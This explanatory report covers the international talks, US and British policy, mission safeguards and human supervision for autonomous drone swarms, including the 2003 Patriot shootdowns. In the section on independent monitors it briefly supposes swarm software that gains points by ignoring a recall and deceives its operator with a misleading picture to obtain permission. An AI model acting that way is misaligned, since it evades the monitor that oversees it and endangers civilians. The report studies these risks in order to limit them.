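| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | No use, and no manufacture or transfer, with narrow exceptions | Restrictions remain, but the chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer |
| Predictability and reliability | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement, although the July 2026 draft had one |
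| Accountability | Principle and practical measures | Measures remain, but France found practical implementation lacking |

The chair explained the removal of the manufacturing paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

The limit on the number of attacks was still in the draft when the session began, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the talks on 1 September. The chair's later suggestions omitted it, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. Neither the chair's nor Human Rights Watch's summary of the final report mentions whether it was. Panama complained afterwards that the report lacked guidance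 on how to apply human judgement and control in practice.

The final report classifies a weapon as autonomous by what it can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for, but excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have selected. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before adoption that this exclusion covers a particular formation but not a class of targets. The US directive makes the same distinction. The 30-drone mission therefore involves an autonomous weapon under both texts.

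A weapon counts as autonomous only if it can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This may leave a loophole. Sari notes the objection that a weapon could fall outside the definition if a person rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. He would look instead at which parts of target selection people actually do.

### Control over the weapon or its effects

Delegations argued for days about moving "control" in front of "human judgment". Israel said the old phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control of the system. In its view, people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Turkey stated for the record that the final text should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of use. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where missiles may arrive within seconds and a person has no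 time to intervene meaningfully.

The ICRC's delegate agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but said people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A commander whose swarm loses its link in the sixth minute could still meet that requirement by having set limits that keep the swarm's effects lawful for the remaining 14 minutes. If all 30 strikes count as one "specific attack", the commander might meet it by limiting the total damage, without anticipating where each drone would strike.

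The ICRC and Canada disagree more sharply over whether the practical measures are compulsory. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, although the details may vary. Canada said that the measures needed depend on context, and denied that the law already requires them or that they must all be applied together. Under Canada's approach, a commander could decide that a tight time limit made a recall system unnecessary. That may be sensible over an empty sea, but it lets the commander who wants to launch decide which safeguards are needed.

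### Existing law or a new treaty

Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. The United States has also focused on explaining how existing rules apply. In 2025, US delegates called "human judgment and control" a new term and said IHL does not require it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

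Their argument has some merit. Article 57 and the matching customary rules already forbid a careless activation, so a treaty that only repeated them would add little. The ICRC itself derives the requirement to control a weapon's effects from existing law. But existing law does not make clear when a commander must finish verifying a target, and it sets no specific limits on how long a swarm may search for targets or how many attacks it may make.

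The ICRC therefore wants rules that go further. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but may carry only civilians by the afternoon. The 30-drone mission would comply with these rules, provided its software did not also accept lorries or buses as targets. Ukraine's reported "Terminator" test, in which drones hunted soldiers, would violate the ban on targeting people.

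Most states want a binding instrument, although the count depends on the question asked. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

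The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The parties gave the expert group two more years to produce an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Some delegations had objected to "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start treaty negotiations had failed.

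Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its parties can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

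## Operating procedures that limit unintended harm

While states negotiate in Geneva, the armed force that uses a drone swarm sets most of the detailed limits on it. A standard operating procedure is a written sequence of steps and limits that a unit must follow. In US documents, the term is "tactics, techniques and procedures". Each step guards against a particular failure but can itself fail, so a force needs several steps that would fail for different reasons.

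### Approving the weapon

Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy on weapon autonomy, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. These reviews should stop a weapon that no commander could use lawfully, such as a swarm that cannot stay within a set area.

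Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that select only equipment as targets in order to defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

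The 30-drone swarm fits none of these exemptions, because it searches for vehicles to attack. If the drones had an autonomous mode, the swarm would need both reviews even if the unit planned to have an operator choose every target. But the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not mention sudden or massed attacks, so a unit might argue that drones hunting air-defence launchers are defending the other drones. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, and the directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

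An approval can also go out of date. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved, and somebody has to decide what counts as substantial. Outsiders can hardly check that decision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the Pentagon about how it was carrying out the reviews, which yielded little information.

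### Testing

Testers look for failures that a review on paper would miss. The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It also requires analysis of emergent behaviour, which for a swarm means flying the drones together as well as singly. Testers cannot try every situation. If each of 30 drones can be searching, attacking, returning or out of contact, there are 4³⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. Counting only how many drones are in each state reduces this to 5,456 combinations, which a simulation could cover, but each can occur over different ground and in different weather.

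To be 95% confident that a swarm causes an unintended engagement in fewer than one mission in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 consecutive missions without one, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05. Few forces could afford that many live flights of 30 drones, so testers would have to run most of the missions in simulation, which leaves out anything its developers did not think of.

The directive requires that developers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, and that testers check afterwards that critical safety features still work. A unit that urgently wants a fix for a new enemy decoy has an obvious reason to skip the testing, but the update will carry any new mistake to all 30 drones. Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 also require a person to review and approve any AI-written change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon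 CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

Military AI projects do not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials who were each building a military AI project, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project once it was deployed. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding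 by two-thirds for the office that oversees operational testing.

### Planning the mission

The planner turns the commander's intention into limits that software can apply. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. A cautious plan for the 30-drone mission might contain these settings:

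| Limit | Setting | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence, a boundary held in software | No attack within 200 metres of the edge of the box | A false position |
| Time | No new attack after minute 18 | A clock set by false satellite signals |
| Target list | Named types of armoured vehicle, no ambulances | Software that cannot tell them apart |
| No-strike list | No attack within 50 metres of a listed building; the list expires after an hour | A clinic that nobody has reported |
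| Number of attacks | Ten, because only ten drones carry warheads | Nothing, but all ten attacks could be wrong |
| Arming | Warhead stays safe until the drone is inside the box | A faulty switch or a false position |
| Lost link | No new attack once the operator's permission is two minutes old | A unit that lengthens the period to resist jamming |

The 200-metre margin inside the outer boundary allows for error. At 100 km/h, a drone that takes three seconds to detect the boundary and turn travels about 83 metres in that time. An ordinary position error might add 50 metres, and the warhead may endanger people up to 50 metres beyond that. The margin shrinks the area open to attack from 12 square kilometres to 9.4. A commander who finds that too small may be tempted to move the outer boundary outward instead, but the margin would then no longer protect a village just beyond the original boundary.

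The expiry time limits the use of old data, as in the earlier example of the clinic that opened after planners had loaded the list. A one-hour limit would have blocked that launch until someone loaded a new list, but the new list would have helped only if someone had reported the clinic.

Software has trouble enforcing a limit on a swarm's total attacks, because a drone that has lost contact cannot count how many the others have made. In a swarm of 30, arming only ten drones and sending the rest as scouts limits the total even if every link fails. It also gives up two-thirds of the swarm's firepower, so many commanders would probably refuse.

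### Checks before launch

A good flight plan does not prevent harm if the drones are loaded with a different one. On 21 December 2024, drones collided and fell during a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one of them seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. A light show is not strictly a swarm, but its crew, like a swarm's commander, activated a large group of aircraft relying on settings loaded beforehand.

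In its preliminary report, the US National Transportation Safety Board described two errors that together caused the drone show accident. The show's alignment was seven degrees off, and the final file of launch settings had not been sent to all the drones.

The missing file and the wrong angle need different checks. To detect a missing file, every drone can send back a short code computed from its settings, and the ground station can refuse to launch until all the codes match. The codes would still match if every drone held the same wrong angle, so someone also has to compare the planned paths with something outside the system, such as a surveyed landmark. The angle error would be worse on a military scale. If the 30-drone mission's box were rotated seven degrees around one corner, the far end of its four-kilometre side would be almost 500 metres from where the commander drew it, well beyond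 the 200-metre margin.

A crew that has completed a checklist a hundred times and never found a fault may start ticking the boxes without looking. An automatic launch block is harder to ignore, although a unit under fire will want a way to override it.

### Arming and the independent monitor

Launching the drones, switching on target selection and arming the warheads should each require a separate action, so that one mistake cannot trigger all three. The directive requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions, and an interface that clearly shows which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The physical button added to the US Navy's drone boats after the towing accident serves the same purpose.

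Arming a warhead only for the final approach protects people along the route, but it does less for people near the target. The apartment building in Zaporizhzhia was so close to the petrol station that even a warhead armed this late might have been live when the drone hit the wall.

During the flight, a second program can check the first. An independent monitor is a small program, preferably on its own processor, that sits between the swarm software and the controls that carry out an attack. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The swarm software may be too complex to test fully, but the monitor applies only a few rules, and testers can check those thoroughly. In the 30-drone mission, it would allow an attack only if all of these were true:

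- The aim point is inside the reduced box.
- Fewer than 18 minutes have passed since activation.
- The operator's latest permission is less than two minutes old.
- No listed building is within 50 metres of the aim point.
- No recall order has arrived.

If an attack does not meet the required conditions, the monitor program blocks it and sends the drone to a holding point or home. The monitor needs its own source of position, such as landmarks, or false satellite signals will give both it and the program it checks the wrong location.

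None of the five rules concerns what the vehicle is. To block an attack on an ambulance, a monitor would have to recognise ambulances, which would require the same kind of image software whose mistakes it is meant to catch. So the monitor can confine an attack on the wrong target to the box and the 18 minutes, but it can't detect that the target is wrong.

A separate processor that controls the warhead is useful against a goal conflict, such as when software has learned to gain points by ignoring a recall. If the software cannot alter the processor's rules, it cannot use the warhead without permission. It could still obtain new permission by showing the operator a misleading picture.

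### Lost contact and recall

With permissions that expire, drones that lose contact can start new attacks only until their current permission runs out. If the link fails in the sixth minute, they must stop starting new attacks by the eighth minute, instead of minute 18. A commander who does not want jamming to end the attack so soon might choose a ten-minute permission, but would be accepting that nobody could correct a mistake for up to ten minutes.

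The directive requires a swarm to stop or request operator input when it can't keep to the intended time and area. Losing contact does not by itself require the swarm to stop, but a swarm without a link can't request input, so it must stop if it can't stay within those limits.

A recall has to reach every drone. If each drone has a 99% chance of receiving the order, the chance that all 30 receive it is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Sending it three times would raise this to 99.997% if the failures were independent, but a hill that blocks the first transmission will probably block the next two. Each drone should therefore acknowledge the order, so that the operator knows which ones are still searching for targets. A drone that is already diving may still hit someone even if it receives the order.

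### Recovery and reporting

Drones that find no target may return with their warheads. If 20 of 30 drones return and each fuze has a 2% chance of failing to go back to its safe setting, there is a 33% chance that at least one is live. The ground crew has to treat all of them as live, keep people away from the landing area and account for all 30 drones. A miscount could leave a warhead in a field for a farmer to find. Drones can destroy themselves instead, but then they explode wherever they happen to be.

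After the mission, the unit should save the images used to choose each target, the messages between drones and the exact software version, and report near misses as well as wrong attacks. The directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit the technology and that data collection continue after initial operational testing. Reports matter more for swarms than for most weapons because a flaw in one swarm is probably present in every other swarm with the same software. After an unexplained wrong attack, it is prudent to ground all swarms with that software until someone finds the cause.

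The reporting step fails easily. The drone with the best record of a mistaken attack destroys that record when it explodes, and jamming can stop it from sending a copy first. The first report also comes from the unit whose conduct is in question, and a commander who needs the swarm again soon has a motive to call the attack an isolated incident.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The American part of these rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Donald Trump on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as well as for rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A swarm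 that keeps attacking after losing its link would have trouble meeting that definition.

The memorandum also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off a weapon during a war, but it also means that a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous flaw could not ground the affected drones without that approval.

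The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had not released a revised directive by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. No published revision was known in early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Officials may have finished a revision without publishing it, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the timetable in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights on an ally's territory after an incident there. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. His questions included whether allies receive briefings about autonomous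 weapons on their territory and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm.

The point about manipulation applies especially to swarms, because their drones share the same flaws. But Gallego wrote his letter about the revision a week after the order, when nobody outside the Pentagon had seen it. He identified what haste could damage, though he could not show that officials planned to remove any particular safeguard.

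### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress may put some of the directive into law, which would prevent a defence secretary from rewriting those parts alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Liang reports that the bill would write the existing review process into law and require ways for operators to intervene, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how each system selected its targets. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would address part of the reporting problem. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

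The Senate text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democrats (Coons and Reed, 2026), although the details may differ. The bill is stricter than the directive in that an approval would last only three years, so a swarm could not rely indefinitely on tests from an earlier war. But it is looser in other respects. The research chief would carry out both reviews, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs only before fielding, and the policy chief would lose the power to refuse. The bill would also exempt a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary, after a review, found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

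Negotiators were still working on the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. If they drop the safeguards, Congress may revive them later, since Democrats won both chambers in November and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to field such weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operating capability by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, and support there looked tenuous in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM,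 As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Pentagon memo adds that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

### British rules

Britain bases its policy on the use of AI rather than the type of weapon. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". It does not require real-time human supervision, since a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles may have to respond faster than its crew can. JSP 936, a 2024 directive, covers AI across British defence, including software that only advises people. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life.

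The British rules therefore cover target-recommendation software, which Directive 3000.09 largely leaves to other policies. The American rules specify more clearly who must approve an autonomous weapon and when. Neither country's published policy gives a maximum area, search time or error rate, so under either policy the commander of the 30-drone mission would have to work out the settings in the table.

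### Delay and haste

"The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said when he announced the command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Delay can also kill people, because soldiers waiting for a weapon that shoots down drones remain exposed to them. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's approval processes for such weapons as historically lengthy. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April warns that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

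It is much less clear that Directive 3000.09 causes the delay. Its senior review already exempts semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against incoming drones, and urgent cases can get a waiver. Without published figures on the number and length of reviews, nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much time cutting them would save.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues for caution from his experience as a soldier. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and two fellow US Army Rangers were wounded. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, where enemies hide among civilians. His example is awkward for his case, since human judgment failed and he accepts that AI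 might have flagged a contradiction. But his distinction between settings is useful, because a swarm over an empty sea could reasonably face a quicker review than one over a road that ambulances use.

In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the new command's organisers wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems expand. Relying on combat performance is risky because it shows whether a weapon hits things but is poor evidence about rare mistakes. Even 100 missions without a known wrong attack are compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, and many wrong attacks on a battlefield never become known. The present directive would still apply to combat trials, since its definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use.

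Many of the safeguards take so little time that cutting them would gain almost nothing. Comparing settings files takes seconds, and using a monitor or a separate arming switch adds little time to a mission once engineers have built it. The slow steps are the senior reviews and the tests in new conditions. It is better to save time on the reviews, for example by giving officials a deadline, because shorter tests would leave the commander without the error rates needed to judge whether an attack is lawful.

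## Human supervision after launch, and what training adds

Even a carefully planned mission can go wrong in the air, and the last protection is then a supervisor who can call off the attack. To prevent harm, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide to stop, and get the command to the drones, which may keep attacking in the meantime.

### Stopping the swarm in time

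Suppose the 30-drone swarm strikes every seven seconds, and its first strike hits a civilian lorry that the software mistook for an armoured vehicle. The supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice and understand the mistake and 10 to decide, and the command takes another 5 to reach every drone. In those 35 seconds the swarm makes five more strikes, the last just as the command arrives.

The number of further strikes is the total delay divided by the time between strikes, rounded down.

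| Situation | Delay | Further strikes |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 35 seconds | 5 |
| The supervisor decides instantly | 25 seconds | 3 |
| Drones cannot break off in the last 8 seconds of a dive | 43 seconds | 6 |
| Pictures reach the supervisor 30 seconds late | 65 seconds | 9 |
| The swarm strikes every 40 seconds | 35 seconds | 0 |
| The link has failed and the drones continue | No limit | Up to 29 |

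Slowing the swarm helps more than hurrying the supervisor. If the supervisor reacted twice as fast, there would still be two more strikes before they could intervene. At one strike every 40 seconds, they could intervene before the next strike, but 30 strikes would take more than 19 minutes, and the enemy's vehicles would move in that time. A quicker compromise is to pause once, after the first strike, so that the supervisor can look at the result. The pause would reveal a flaw that makes the software misread every lorry, but not one that first appears at the twelfth vehicle.

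If the supervisor has to approve each strike, there is no such race, because the drones wait for an answer. This slows the attack. At ten seconds per target, 30 approvals take five minutes, and a vehicle driving at 40 km/h moves about 110 metres while the supervisor looks at its picture.

Human supervision ends when the link is lost. Under the cautious plan for this mission, permissions expire after two minutes, which limits the damage, but a swarm that had just received a new permission could begin 17 more strikes before that permission expired. At this speed, arming only ten drones, as the plan also specifies, would protect people better than the expiry time.

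### Surprises on the screen

A supervisor has to pick out the one drone that matters from many that are behaving normally. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report which of four colours it had been. They also rated how hard they were working.

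Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next made no consistent difference to accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, participants did worse than when it stayed the same, and when it fell by that much they did slightly better. A supervisor could face such a rise when the link to a dozen drones comes back at once, which is also when those drones most need checking. After a small reduction, participants tended to rate their workload as high as, or higher than, when the number had stayed the same. Several said they felt relieved when the number dropped, but some of the strain seemed to remain.

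The experiment was small and involved no weapons, and software can usually report a missing drone automatically, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. It provides some evidence that sudden changes take up attention, but it cannot establish how many armed drones one person can supervise.

### When to leave a swarm alone

Some apparent faults disappear if the supervisor does nothing. When drones in a swarm respond to their neighbours, a command takes time to spread, and the swarm may look disorganised until it does. A second command sent too early can make things worse. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for the fact that a swarm sometimes does better if its operator leaves it alone for a while.

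Suppose the operator orders the 30 drones to turn north, and the turn takes 25 seconds to spread through the swarm. After ten seconds, half the drones point north and the rest still point east, which looks like a malfunction. If the operator sends a correction then, the process restarts and the swarm settles after 35 seconds at the earliest. It may never settle if the operator sends a correction every ten seconds.

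People can learn to judge when to give a swarm a new command. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2015), Sasanka Nagavalli and colleagues had people redirect a simulated swarm from one formation to another. With practice, people gave the new command at close to the best time, and a display of how far the swarm had settled helped them.

The same patience is dangerous when a drone is about to hit the wrong vehicle. Designers can avoid this conflict by separating orders to change course from orders to stop attacking. Changing course may require the drones to coordinate, but each drone can stop attacking without waiting for its neighbours. The supervisor can then learn to order a stop immediately, while still waiting before steering the swarm.

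### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known evidence that one person can direct a large swarm comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021 a team led by the defence company Raytheon BBN took its robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

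The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, viewed a model of the town, and chose from a menu of tactics such as surveying a building. Software usually picked the vehicles and planned their routes. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback choosing a play.

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and background sound. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these measurements into a workload score out of 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores (3.1%) reached that level, or about half an hour in total.

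The amount of overload varied. On the day distinguished visitors came to watch, the commander tried to get 91 vehicles moving at once, and 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken stretch of overload came the next day, while the communications network was repeatedly failing, and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. A swarm striking every seven seconds would use up 30 drones in less time than that. One commander recalled "flying blind", giving orders when the reported positions were at least half a minute old.

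Both commanders had helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017, so an ordinary soldier might find the job harder. Watching the display was a large part of the job, but the headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual part of the workload using an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and stress probably inflated some scores.

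The "one person" count also leaves out the team members who changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the work among five roles. Its commander followed events on the screen but did not command the swarm directly. An operator gave the orders, and an engineer monitored the drones' health and the network.

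The robots found their targets by reading printed codes on boxes and walls, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a troop carrier or an ambulance. Live video might have helped with such a decision, but in earlier exercises the team had found it of little use outdoors because of poor images and limited bandwidth. The trials support the claim that an expert can launch and redirect about a hundred robots, but they measured how busy the commanders were and provide no evidence on how many wrong targets a commander would have caught.

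### Automation bias

A supervisor who has time to check a machine's output may still accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for this bias among 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. In some rounds participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in others that it was still being tested and trained.

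Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested AI, but followed the AI more often when testing was unfinished. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least AI background switched answers 20% of the time after AI advice, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%.

A little knowledge may therefore make people more willing to defer to a machine, in which case a two-day familiarisation course could backfire. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, rather than training them, and they may have differed in other ways too. Switching is also sensible when the advice is correct. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5, so many of them had good reason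 to want help.

Participants who were better at the task switched only slightly less often after AI advice, by about one percentage point for each extra practice round they got right.

Bad experiences with software can lead people to trust it too little or too much. Larwood and colleagues give the invented example of an air traffic controller whose software makes recommendations that take too long to understand. The controller may begin to ignore the software or follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If a swarm supervisor has approved 200 targets in a row, the software may be excellent or the supervisor may have stopped looking, and only a planted error would show which is true.

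Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public, arguing that junior personnel do this kind of identification and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently from the public. Their argument is doubtful for soldiers whose instructors have told them to trust the system, as the US Army told its Patriot crews to do.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Like swarm supervisors, Patriot crews had to check the system's identification of a target in very little time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

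The trouble began long before the war, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode.

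That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each shot. The Army came away confident in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this reliance on automation, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

#### The Tornado

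In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an identification request and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator instantly.

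The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and did not warn the crew. Patriot's computer also used very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them.

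The Patriot crew had little else to check the symbol against. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

The Army had trained its crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training covered generic threats and did not focus on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

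US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on failed identification equipment and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it. Having a person decide to fire added little protection, because almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check.

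#### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had units leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired a Patriot missile. Near the end of its flight, the missile switched on its seeker to search for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

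Because of the safeguard, one command had two meanings. A swarm could have the same flaw if its pause button queued attacks. A supervisor who pressed "resume" to restart the search would also release every queued attack. A safer design would discard the queue and make the drones reassess each target.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

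#### The reforms

The Air Force, which had authority over Patriot's fire, responded by forbidding the units to shoot without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for the units to request approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war.

Later changes were more useful. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added more oversight of firing decisions. It put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews how to question the system's identifications. The British board's reviewer recommended checking every aircraft's identification equipment by radio after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every way that equipment could fail.

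In 2017 Hawley still considered the reforms incomplete. Courses were not much longer, and the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests, crews still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script. Hawley had predicted the problem and so had some stake in the diagnosis, but the British board independently reached the same view of the training.

### What training can teach

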